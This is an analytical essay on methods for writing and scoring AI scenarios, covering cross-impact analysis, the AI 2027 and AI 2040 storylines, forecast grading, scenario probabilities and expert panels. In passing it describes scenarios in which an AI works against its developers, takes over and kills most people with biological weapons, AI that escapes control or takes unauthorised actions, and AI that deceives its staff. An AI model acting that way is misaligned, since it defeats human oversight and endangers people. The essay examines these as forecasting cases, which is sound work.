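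The Centre for Future Generations turned each of the nine parameters into a yes-or-no question. One is whether AI can speed up the whole process of AI research at least threefold. Others are whether anyone has a reliable method for keeping highly capable AI working toward its developers' goals, and whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, have agreed to restrict the most advanced models. Clear thresholds make the combinations easier to judge, but they treat a world where AI doubles the speed of research the same as one where AI doesn't speed it up at all.

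Nine yes-or-no questions make 512 combinations. The team looked for pairs and triplets of answers that it could discard, and one triplet shows why pairs are not always enough:

- One developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors.
- The best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one.
- No multilateral agreement on AI exists.

Any two of these can be true together. With an agreement, for instance, the leader could be an international consortium. The Centre said all three cannot be true at once, because without an agreement the leader would be a company. Taken literally, though, all three hold if a Chinese company is a year ahead of everyone. By discarding the triplet, the team may have excluded a future that many governments would want to prepare for.

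The four exclusions that the Centre for Future Generations describes would together reduce the 512 combinations to 210. The much larger reduction, from hundreds to about ten main narratives, came from grouping similar worlds and asking which were most relevant to policy. Most of the selection in this case was therefore ordinary judgement, although morphological analysis can look rigorous because it begins with every combination.

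The Centre also made one of its four exclusions on grounds of relevance. It dropped the combination of powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with no large-scale misuse. It did so "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse mattered more for policy and the set had to stay manageable. A government deciding whether to restrict such models would want to see the excluded case, because a restriction would then have drawbacks and little benefit. The set does show some of the appeal of open models, since Europe builds on them in the Plateau scenario, but those are smaller systems in a world where AI has run into technical limits.

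The write-up seems to contain a slip. It lists the discarded pair as open-weight models with inadequate guardrails, but by the Centre's own definitions, discarding that pair would remove the worlds with misuse and keep the harmless ones. The intention is clear enough from the explanation. Readers can spot the problem only because the Centre published its exclusions, and more teams should publish theirs.

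The team also ruled out an arms race between the United States and China unless AI can greatly accelerate AI research, reasoning that governments would otherwise be unlikely to treat AI as a national security priority. This is questionable, because governments may start racing when they only expect AI to become that capable. The Open Frontier scenario, in the British set, combines slow progress with rival American and Chinese spheres of influence, cyberwarfare between states and conflict in East Asia.

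Outside reviewers challenged a different assumption made by the Centre for Future Generations, that a state-backed AI race would lead to acute conflict. Their feedback persuaded the Centre that a long, tense standoff was also possible. Checking the combinations could not have revealed this assumption, because none of the nine questions covered whether a race ends in war. The Arms Race scenario now has two endings, as do the other four scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy and Take-off). To help readers compare the scenarios, the Centre plots them on two loosely defined axes, the speed of progress and how concentrated development is.

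### Which worlds hold together

In cross-impact balance analysis, analysts score how much each state of a factor raises or lowers the likelihood of each state of every other factor, instead of judging whether the two states could coexist. A computer then checks every combination of states and keeps those in which each factor is in the state that the others, taken together, favour most. *Polyscene* (2026) credits the method to Weimer-Jehle.

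For example, influences on adoption could be scored from −3 (strongly discourages wide adoption) to +3 (strongly encourages it). The scores here are invented. Fast progress might score +2, because better AI is worth more to companies. AI that often escapes control might score −3, because companies are afraid of it. Intense international rivalry might score +2, because nobody feels able to wait. In a world with all three, the total is +1 and wide adoption fits best, much as in Take-Off. If a calmer international situation replaces the rivalry and scores 0, the total falls to −1 and limited adoption fits better. The analyst then repeats the calculation for each of the other factors, and discards the combination if any of them is in a state other than the one that fits best.

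With these scores, fast progress and low adoption can go together, provided that AI is hard to control and countries are not racing. A simple pairwise check would have to either allow the pair in every scenario or forbid it in every scenario. Scoring takes more work because influence can run in both directions, so each pair of states needs two scores. Six factors with five states each would need 750 scores, twice the number of cells in the simpler check.

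Schweizer and Kriegler (2012) used the method to look for internally consistent futures under-represented in the emissions scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body. An analyst could do the same for the British scenarios by scoring all 15,625 combinations and checking whether any consistent ones differ greatly from the five that the Office wrote. The scores would still be opinions, so they would not settle which futures matter, but the Office would have specific omissions to defend or correct.

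A high consistency score does not guarantee a good scenario. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026), which describes a process where AI systems act as the experts, warns that this kind of consistency is necessary for a coherent story but not sufficient. The factors may rest on assumptions that clash once someone writes them into a narrative. Consistency may not always be necessary, either. The method favours worlds whose parts have settled into balance, which may not be the case during a period of rapid change. For example, AI could improve much faster than companies and laws adapt. Even if that mismatch could not last for decades, it might well exist in 2030.

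A consistent combination also doesn't include an account of how the world reached it. *Polyscene*, a program that searches for diverse scenarios, therefore accepts a combination only if some sequence of steps leads to it from the starting point.

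## Writing one detailed future

A storyline shows, in dated steps, how the world gets from the present to a particular future, which a grid or a table of scores leaves out. The best-known storylines about AI come from Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the first in August 2021 while working at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, OpenAI hired him a year later, he left in a public dispute in mid-2024, and he founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel. That sequel, *AI 2027*, came out in April 2025.

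### The case for a story

In *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), the first storyline, Kokotajlo complained that serious conversation about the future stays abstract. People argue about whether AI will go from roughly human ability to far beyond it quickly or slowly (a fast or slow "takeoff"), but they rarely describe what either would look like in a particular year. They may be using the same words while imagining quite different worlds. Kokotajlo told Collier that swapping stories could clear up some of this confusion (*Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier, 2026).

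Writing the steps down also tests the author's beliefs. It may show that a possibility that sounded crazy needs only reasonable steps, or that a likely-sounding one has plot holes nobody can fill. It sometimes raises new questions too. In Kokotajlo's story, hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots by 2026, and many ask about the chatbots' feelings. He had to decide how the chatbots would answer, a question he says he would not otherwise have thought of. He concluded that companies would train them to give whatever account was well received, so their replies would reveal little about what they felt, if anything.

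Writing forwards also gives an author less opportunity to start with an ending and arrange events to reach it, as most storytellers do. But an author who writes 2022 before thinking about 2026 will probably still end up with an AI takeover if they already expect one.

A dated story also gives critics specific claims to dispute. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, an AI system kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that a world with such powerful AI would also have much better defences against disease. His objection is more useful than calling the whole story science fiction, because the authors can add these defences to the story and see whether the attack still works.

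### Building it

In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, treated it as having happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and so on. He began with GPT-3, OpenAI's text-predicting model of 2020, and kept asking what developers would obviously try next. They would train it to hold a conversation, then let it write notes to itself while working on a problem, then combine several copies so that one could check another's work. In this way he predicted chatbots, step-by-step reasoning and AI agents more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

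Trend models limited what he could make up. Using work by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumed that by 2025 better methods would cut the computing needed to train a large model to a tenth, and that the price of computing would also fall to a tenth. A model that would have cost $1 billion to train in 2020 would then cost $10 million. The story has to fit that price, for example in how many companies can afford to train such a model.

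For *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and four co-authors used shorter steps and many more numbers. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on trend extrapolation, expert comments and role-playing exercises, and used separate models of the trends to estimate how soon each milestone in the story could come. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which automates coding early in 2027 and then uses its AI to speed up AI research. By the end of the year it has superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at every cognitive task.

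The story branches in October 2027, when OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that their newest system is working against them and a small committee has to decide whether to keep using it. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using it, and the AI eventually takes over. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee switches to a more transparent system, and a handful of people end up with enormous power. The race ending was written first, and the slowdown ending was added to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. The fork shows clearly what depends on one decision, but it provides little variety because both endings share every event up to October 2027, including the speed of progress that most critics doubt.

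### How the 2021 story fared

In *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025), an outside grader identified 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024. The grader's marks for each year add up to 19 right, nine ambiguous or partly right, and seven wrong. The share marked right fell from seven of nine in 2022 to seven of 16 in 2024, as one would expect if each year builds on guesses about the year before.

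These marks are rough because the grader spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after hearing from Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*. One of the 35 predictions was just that in 2022 "the hype is building". But the seven that failed weren't easy, since the grader judged each to have been at least speculative when Kokotajlo wrote it.

The technical predictions were more accurate than the social ones. Kokotajlo expected that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger and more about letting them work longer before answering, and that useful AI assistants would arrive in 2026. He also expected the United States and China to struggle over chips, though he put this in 2024 and it began in 2022. The story was wrong that new factories would end the chip shortage in 2024, and that AI propaganda would divide the internet into separate political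 territories, each with its own technology. It also mentions in passing that Kamala Harris won the 2024 election, which she lost.

Even some correct technical predictions had the wrong explanation. In the story, AI agents emerge when developers train language models on games, especially the negotiation game Diplomacy. Companies actually trained them on coding, mathematics and web research. Kokotajlo told Collier that he should have done more rough calculations on the business side, because processing video games is expensive and would bring in little revenue.

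This pattern makes sense because an author can often infer the next technical step from the available technology, but has no comparable guide to how voters or governments will react. It also makes storylines less useful for learning about arms races and treaties, which depend on politics.

The published story stopped at 2026. Kokotajlo later explained that AI takes over in his unfinished draft of 2027. He thinks many readers who expected to wait another 20 years or more thought the published part was about right and did not notice where it was heading. So a story can also hide a disagreement if it ends before the step people disagree about.

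### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on the quantitative measures at roughly 65% of the story's pace. The team gave each prediction a multiplier, where 1 means that reality kept up with the story and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the story, valuations reach $500 billion two months later, in June, but OpenAI took six months to get there. By simple division, that is about a third of the story's pace.

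| Measure | In *AI 2027* | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| A valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's lead over its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The team had 15 quantitative predictions, including seven about computing power. It averaged the multipliers within each category and then across categories, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the type of average. Averaging all 15 directly would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%. The team preferred the lower figures because it was more certain about computing power than about what AI can do with a given amount of it. That is reasonable, but the choice of averaging method changed the result more than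 most of the individual predictions could have.

Some of the multipliers are also debatable. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a trajectory from the team's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown on a graph the team had shared, which contained an error. The measure of how much AI speeds up AI research had the lowest score, 17%. In a discussion on the website Second Thoughts, the team explained that this mostly reflected a lower estimate of the starting point. After *AI 2027* came out, METR had published a trial in which software developers worked more slowly with early-2025 AI tools than without them.

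In the story, takeoff begins at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, reaching that point would take about 32 months, until late 2027, and superintelligence would move from the end of 2027 to mid-2029. The team expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, so it settled on a takeoff running from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and used 75% for their calculations. Progress may well have sped up, but the new estimate does not measure quite the same thing as the old one, because they had also dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, one of the clearest misses. They also judged the story's chapter on mid-2026 to be more of a miss, since they saw no sign that the Chinese government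 had merged the country's AI projects, as it does in the story.

A single figure for pace also hides how unevenly events arrived. The *AI 2027 Tracker*, an outside tally from April 2026, listed 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, although ten of these were only on track. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software flaws on its own, about a year before this happens in the story. An earlier check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), was more favourable and put reality only about a month behind the story. But the story was then less than six months old, so a one-month delay meant a pace of roughly 80%.

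### The model under the story

Some of the most detailed criticism of *AI 2027* concerned the trend model behind it. One version of the model had each doubling of the time horizon take about 10% less time than the one before, as in the OECD's fastest trajectory. If the first doubling takes T months, then all the later ones together, however many there are, cannot push the total past a fixed limit:

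T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T

With a first doubling of five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whatever its length at the start. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a physicist who writes as titotal, argues that the forecasters had not justified this kind of curve. Defenders can answer that an AI able to do any software task would have no finite horizon, so the curve must bend upwards at some point. This is a good reason to expect a bend, but it does not show when it will happen.

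Lifland and colleagues now say that forecasting from time horizons has "huge weaknesses", partly because people disagree so strongly about the bend. They give more weight to estimates of how much AI speeds up coding. Lifland had also distrusted the old model, whose forecast for an AI that outperforms the best human coders was December 2028. His own median was 2030, which he now thinks looks closer to the truth. In the story, this happens in March 2027.

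*AI 2027*'s authors considered 2027 roughly the most likely single year, but their medians were later. Replying to a critical post, *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule*, a team member put them between about 2028 and 2033. The most likely year can come well before the median, so readers who took the title as the authors' central estimate were mistaken. A team that wants to avoid this misunderstanding should probably not put a year in the title.

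### Likely steps, unlikely stories

A more general objection applies to any storyline. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. They told people about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice. In one version of the experiment, about 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

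Professional forecasters made a similar mistake. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be broken off. The second group gave higher odds, even though its scenario excluded any break without an invasion. The invasion made the break easier to imagine. Tversky and Kahneman thought this effect helped explain the appeal of scenarios and the illusory insight they often provide.

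A story becomes less likely with each uncertain step it adds. If it has ten independent steps and each has a 90% chance of happening, the whole story has a 35% chance. If each step has an 80% chance, the whole story has an 11% chance. Kokotajlo accepts the general point, and told Collier that a full story is far less likely to be true than a few targeted claims.

One reply is that the steps are not independent. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be easy, with a 98% chance for each step, or hard, with a 62% chance for each step. The average for each step is still 80%, but the chance of all ten is about 41%, nearly four times the 11% you get by multiplying as if the steps were independent.

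But this reply works only if each step's probability was estimated separately. Kokotajlo writes each year assuming the earlier years went as described. If he thinks a step is 90% likely given everything before it, he has already accounted for the correlation, and the chance of ten such steps all happening is still about 35%. Correlation also cannot make a story more likely than its least likely step.

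The other reply is that a storyline stands for a whole class of similar futures. Kokotajlo never claimed that every detail would come true, and it hardly matters whether the leading company is called OpenBrain. Grading by pace uses this idea, since it treats the same events at three-quarters of the speed as a partial success. But nobody said in advance which changes would take reality outside the class, so it is unclear whether a future in which China never merges its AI projects still counts as *AI 2027*. A list of the few steps on which the rest depends, made before publication, could answer this objection. It would give the class a boundary, and someone could then estimate the probability of the class.

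This also weakens the demand that critics name the step that fails, because a critic can find every step likely and still think the whole story will probably not happen.

### Nearcasting

A writer can shorten a scenario's chain of events by skipping the years before the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed this in *AI Strategy Nearcasting* (2022). Nearcasting means asking what people should do if transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. Karnofsky imagined a company called Magma that expects to build such a system soon with methods close to existing ones. He then asked how its staff could keep the system from deceiving them, and when the system would be safe to release.

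The analyst can work with real companies, laws and training methods instead of first inventing a decade of politics. Repeating the exercise every year or two shows which conclusions keep changing. Karnofsky assumed that transformative AI was about to arrive because this made hard questions easier to answer, and did not claim that it was true. The conclusions still depend on that assumption. His own nearcasts describe a world before ChatGPT, and parts of their advice may not fit a world in which governments and the public already pay attention to AI. Nearcasting suits questions about what a company or ministry should have ready now, and is much less useful for working out how the world might change before transformative AI arrives.

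### A story about what should happen

The AI Futures Project published its next storyline, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. In announcing it, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) said that it describes what should happen, not what will. In the storyline, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They make AI research public so that each can see what the other is doing, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of around 2030. The project calls this Plan A and contrasts it with four alternatives.

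They wrote it as a story because they think most proposals for AI policy fail "scenario scrutiny". They argue that anyone who tries to write a detailed, plausible account of a proposal succeeding will find that it is less likely to work than it seemed or has side effects its supporters did not mention. This is a good test for a plan, but few advocates apply it to their own plans.

*AI 2040* resembles backcasting, a method the Canadian researcher John Robinson named in 1982 in work on energy policy. A backcaster describes a wanted future, then works backwards to find out what would have to happen, and by when. One precedent *AI 2040* cites, the International Energy Agency's roadmap to net zero emissions by 2050, comes close to backcasting, because the agency fixed the end point and derived milestones for each decade.

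*AI 2040* recommends the agreement without predicting that it will happen, then predicts what would follow if it did. This answers the kind of question that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) says forecasters should ask, which is how the future would change if a government acted differently. The weakness of this approach is that no one can check the predictions unless something like the agreement happens.

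It also puts the most doubtful step outside the forecast. In a comment on the announcement, a reader, Tóth Csaba, objected that American politicians would first have to accept the authors' whole view of AI and China. He also asked why a government that feared superintelligence would not simply take over the companies. A backcaster would have had to ask what could lead the two governments to negotiate. An answer to this would improve Plan A more than further detail about the 2030s.

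### When people act on the story

A widely read scenario can change the events it describes. American officials who read *AI 2027* might conclude that a race with China is unavoidable and speed up, which would make the story more accurate. Or they might be alarmed enough to slow down, as its authors would prefer. Sarma and colleagues list this problem as a limitation of current forecasting methods.

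The story has reached powerful people. US Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read it, and according to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026. It is much harder to tell whether the story has changed any decision, because those officials could also see the actual progress of AI.

A forecast is also harder to grade if it influences events. If governments slow AI down because of a warning, the forecast will look wrong even though the warning worked. To deal with this, Lifland and colleagues now forecast what would happen if AI advanced as fast as is technically feasible. That makes the forecast clearer, but if AI advances more slowly than they predicted, graders will have to work out how much of the delay was political before they can call the forecast wrong.

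## Attaching probabilities to scenarios

The British and OECD scenario sets come without probabilities, as sets in Shell's tradition usually do. A department that uses one still has to decide how much money and staff time each scenario deserves. If it ignores likelihood, it will usually end up weighting all the scenarios equally, which is itself an odd probability judgement.

If the five British scenarios are equally likely, Take-Off has a 20% chance. The Department of Health and Social Care kept only three of the five, so an official there who makes the same assumption would give Take-Off 33%, only because the list is shorter.

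The main objection to replacing such numbers with better ones is that anyone who supplied the odds would be making them up. Planners would then focus on the scenario with the highest probability, which defeats the purpose of writing several.

### The climate dispute of 2001

In 2001, climate researchers argued in the journal *Nature* about whether scenarios should be given probabilities. The year before, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions to 2100 and declined to say how likely any of them was. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected to that decision, and Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, defended it.

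Schneider wanted experts to assign probabilities to scenarios. According to the IPCC's (2007) summary of his position, decision-makers will otherwise inevitably assign their own, without the techniques experts use to control known biases. *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2019) repeats his 2002 example that telling policymakers a meteorite could destroy the Earth is useless unless they also hear how likely that is.

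A paper published in *Science* that July shows what he was worried about. In *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming*, Wigley and Raper (2001) set out to interpret the IPCC's range of 1.4 to 5.8°C of warming by 2100. They had no probabilities for the emissions scenarios, so they treated all 35 that they used as equally likely. They combined these with estimates of other uncertainties, such as how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, in more than 100,000 model runs. This gave a 90% chance of warming between 1.7 and 4.9°C, and less than a 1% chance of more than 5.8°C. These figures are more useful than a range alone, but they depend partly on how many high and low scenarios the IPCC's teams happened to write. Wigley and Raper acknowledged that the assumption of equal likelihood needed more work.

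Grübler and Nakicenovic (2001) thought that under deep uncertainty, probabilities elicited from experts might misrepresent what people actually know. Nakicenovic developed this argument with Lempert and colleagues in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (2004). They warned that planners who rely on poor probabilities may prepare for too few futures, and that officials find probabilities most credible when the estimates suit their existing priorities. Officials also tend to treat any published probability distribution as a fact about the world. Ho and colleagues report a related worry that probabilities distract people from the full range of outcomes.

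That last problem remains even when scenario writers leave out probabilities. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a 2007 review for the US Climate Change Science Program, notes that people who receive a low, a middle and a high scenario often take the middle one as a confident prediction. Some developers therefore always write an even number of scenarios.

The review also answers several other objections. One is that scenarios about society can influence the behaviour they describe, so any odds would undermine themselves. The review replies that scenarios without odds can influence behaviour too. Another objection is that nobody can know the probability of a social outcome. The review replies that demographers routinely publish probabilistic population projections, and that a forecaster who knows less can give a wider range, though it concedes that the range may become too wide to be useful.

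The review finds the case for probabilities strongest where the main output is one number, such as emissions, and weakest for rich narratives. By that standard, the OECD's four trajectories, which vary only AI capability, are good candidates, while the five British narratives are poor ones. But the review also says that explicit odds become more valuable as users become more numerous and varied, because the developers can't explain the scenarios to each of them. That is a reason to attach odds to the British narratives, since the Government Office for Science wrote them for every British department.

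The IPCC's scenario teams called their main scenarios "equally sound" and said this did not mean "equally likely". That was an honest description of what they had agreed on, but it was little help to someone deciding how high to build a sea wall.

### Bins that add up to 100%

A forecaster can divide 100% only among outcomes that exclude one another and together cover every case. The British scenarios meet neither condition. The Government Office for Science calls them "not mutually exclusive" and expects the real future to include elements of several, or to move from one into another. AI could follow Augmented Growth until 2028 and then Take-Off. If both scenarios count as having happened, a forecaster could give the five a total of 140% without contradicting herself. The Office also says that the set is not exhaustive, and the chance of a future that resembles none of the five would lower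 the total. The Office was therefore right not to give likelihoods for these scenarios.

One remedy is to keep the stories but attach the probabilities to bins with stated boundaries. The Office already groups its scenarios into three trajectories, in which AI progress slows, continues or takes off. These could be turned into bins if, for example, an independent panel were to test the best available AI on a fixed list of 100 office tasks in December 2030. The thresholds and probabilities here are invented.

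| Bin | Result in December 2030 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI matches a typical worker on fewer than 50 tasks | 35% |
| Continued | AI matches a typical worker on at least 50 tasks, but beats experts on fewer than 90 | 45% |
| Rapid | AI beats experts on at least 90 tasks | 15% |
| Catch-all | The panel produces no valid result | 5% |

Every possible outcome now belongs in exactly one row. The catch-all covers cases such as the panel disbanding, or office work changing so much that the old tasks no longer mean anything. On a more open-ended question, such as what will cause the next economic crisis, the catch-all would have to be "some cause not on this list", and its probability would be much harder to judge.

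The 45% is the probability of the whole bin, which includes Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and many worlds that resemble neither. A separate figure for Transformation Economy would require another boundary, such as whether fewer than 60% of the workers AI replaces find new jobs within a year. The scenario's other details, including the two American companies that dominate the market, would still be illustrations.

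The choice of bins also affects the answers. People tend to start from an equal share for each bin and adjust from there, so splitting "Rapid" into two bins would probably raise the combined probability they give it. They also tend to think of reasons to expect whichever outcome they are considering, so their probabilities often add up to more than 100%. Ho and colleagues cite an extreme case of this among national delegates at the 2015 Paris climate conference.

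Ho and colleagues reduced both problems by asking experts to compare two bins at a time. If someone considers Continued three times as likely as Slow, and Slow twice as likely as Rapid, the probabilities are in the ratio 6 to 2 to 1, or about 67%, 22% and 11% (ignoring the catch-all). Comparing Continued directly with Rapid should then give 6 to 1, and any other answer is inconsistent with the first two.

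In their first study, Ho and colleagues asked 44 developers and users of climate scenarios to compare six ranges of carbon dioxide emissions in 2100, two at a time. They dropped six people whose answers were too inconsistent. The other 38 disagreed widely, but they clearly did not consider all emission levels equally likely, and the middle estimate was about 54 billion tonnes a year. So experts do have unequal odds in mind even when their scenarios come without any. Nobody can check before 2100 whether those odds are any good.

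### The break-even probability

Many decisions need less than a full set of probabilities. Suppose that a precaution costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100 that occurs only if progress is rapid. If p is the probability of rapid progress, the expected loss without the precaution is 100 × p. Buying it costs 10 in every case, so it pays when

100 × p > 10, or p > 10%.

The table's 15% probability of rapid progress is enough to justify the precaution. A colleague who puts the probability at 60% would also take the precaution, so that difference doesn't need to be resolved before acting. Another who puts it at 5% would not, so that disagreement affects the decision.

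The break-even probability is the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it prevents. If the precaution prevents only half of the loss, the figure rises to 20%. If a version that prevents the whole loss costs only 2, the figure falls to 2%, and even the third colleague would pay. So a meeting may be better spent looking for a cheaper precaution than arguing about p. The calculation assumes that the planner cares only about average losses. An organisation that could not survive a loss of 100 should pay at a lower probability.

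Lempert and colleagues recommend a more elaborate version of the same idea. Analysts start with a policy, look for the conditions under which it does badly, and ask how likely those conditions would have to be for another policy to be the better choice. In one climate study they describe, the choice of near-term policy depended mainly on the chance of severe damage and the chance of a highly variable climate. The method still uses probabilities, but only a few, and only late in the analysis. Nakicenovic co-wrote this proposal, so his side of the 2001 dispute was objecting to starting from an expert consensus on odds, and could accept using odds to compare plans.

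The break-even test also makes some advice from Sarma and colleagues more precise. They want planners to prepare for AI scenarios that are plausible and consequential instead of debating precise probabilities. They compare this to planning for a conflict over Taiwan, which governments do even if they consider one unlikely. This is reasonable, but planners also need a way to judge when a plausible scenario is too unlikely to justify the expense, and a break-even figure provides one. The figure is less helpful when precautions against different scenarios compete for the same budget, because the planner then has to rank them and needs better estimates.

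### How LEAP asked about AI scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of more than 300 experts, 60 "superforecasters" (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) and 1,400 members of the public. *Introducing LEAP* describes three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but does not have a transformative impact. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. The moderate scenario lies between them.

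The survey then asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario "as best matching the general level of AI progress". The average expert expected 23% to choose rapid and 28% to choose slow, leaving 49% for moderate. This method turns loose narratives into forecasts that can be scored, because each panelist will have to choose exactly one scenario and the Institute can poll the panel in 2030.

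But a share of panelists is not a probability. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post, pointed this out after the Institute had reported the figures as chances. One expert might see a 23% chance that everyone will call progress rapid and a 77% chance that nobody will. Another might be sure that 23% of the panel will call it rapid whatever happens, because some people are easily impressed. Both would answer 23%. The first should buy the precaution in the break-even example, but the second may see no chance of the loss it prevents. The Institute agreed to qualify its wording, and the version that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes gives the figures as shares of panelists.

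The same post objected that even the slow scenario involves a great deal of progress. The organisers replied that "best matching" also covers slower worlds, and that they had not designed the question to capture extremes. The slow bin's 28% therefore covers both a complete halt in AI progress and steady improvement, so a ministry worried about a plateau would need a separate bin for it.

An average can also hide disagreement that matters for a decision. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts across all questions to differences between experts, and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. If half of a panel put rapid progress at 3% and the other half at 43%, the average would be 23%, which is above the 10% threshold, but half of the members would refuse to pay.

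The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026), the wave published in June 2026, also asked when the rapid scenario would arrive. This question suits planners better in one respect, because they need to have precautions ready by a particular year.

Planners also need to know what would follow if a scenario happened. The Institute put conditional questions to eight experts and ten superforecasters in a separate pilot with METR (2025). It asked them, for example, how likely AI progress would be to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. A group of 18 is too small to represent expert opinion, but such questions can show which part of a scenario people doubt. Two forecasters may agree that AI will match top researchers but disagree about whether anything dramatic would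 follow.

### Scorable questions from scenarios

In *A Better Crystal Ball*, first published in Foreign Affairs in October 2020, Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock, a political scientist who had run experiments on scenario exercises, proposed a way to combine scenarios with forecasts. They thought scenarios often give "too panoramic a view of the future to be useful", as quoted in Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020), while forecasts give a view that is too narrow. They suggested writing scenarios first, then deriving a cluster of short-term questions from each. Forecasters estimate the answers in advance, and the answers serve as signposts.

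A good question must pass the "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. Treasurers Roundtable's *Strategic Foresight* (2021), a set of slides on the method, contrasts "Will I fall in love?", which fails, with "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?", which passes. Once the answer is known, the Brier score measures the error as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.

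The answers can shift the weight between scenarios. Take the Controlled boom and Uncontrolled boom from the matrix in the second section, and suppose that one of the two will happen. The question is whether auditors will find fewer than one unauthorised action per 10,000 tasks in 2027. The scenario writers judge that a "yes" is 80% likely in a Controlled boom and 20% likely in an Uncontrolled one. If forecasters put the chance of a "yes" at 35%, the implied probability c of a Controlled boom follows from

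0.8c + 0.2(1 − c) = 0.35, so c = 25%.

If the auditors do find that few, c rises to 57%. A question with the same answer in both scenarios would not change c, however accurately people forecast it. The writers' figures of 80% and 20% are the weak point, because only one of the two scenarios will happen and nobody can check the figure for the other.

Precise questions can also miss what people care about. *Future Indices*, a paper from CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, calls this the gap between what people can measure and what they want to measure. CSET used a simplified version of Tetlock's method on Foretell, its forecasting platform. For a broad idea such as "U.S.-China tensions", it chose several observable metrics, asked people to forecast each one and combined the results. The combined measure depends less on any single metric, but somebody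 still has to decide whether the metrics together represent tension.

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that works on emerging technologies, applied a similar idea to AI in its AI Pathways project. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote two scenarios after interviewing experts. In the Tool AI pathway, powerful systems that assist people and rarely act on their own provide many of the benefits people expect from AGI. In the d/acc pathway (short for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration), progress comes from many independent groups, with an emphasis on technologies that protect people. The forecasting site Metaculus then opened questions on key milestones in each scenario.

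The project offered $5,000 to the eight people who wrote the best comments on those questions. Because the prize did not reward accuracy, it encouraged people to explain their reasoning more than to get the odds right. Those explanations can still improve a scenario. One reader of the announcement objected that batteries are far too expensive to provide the several days of backup power described in the d/acc pathway for some communities. Both sides could forecast the price of battery storage in a stated year, and their forecasts could then be scored.

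A separate project, also called AI Pathways, came closer to attaching probabilities. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns on risks from AI, wrote four scenarios for 2030 and held a workshop with about 20 people, including professional forecasters. On average, only five or six of them answered each question, and the organisers warned against treating the results as fully authoritative.

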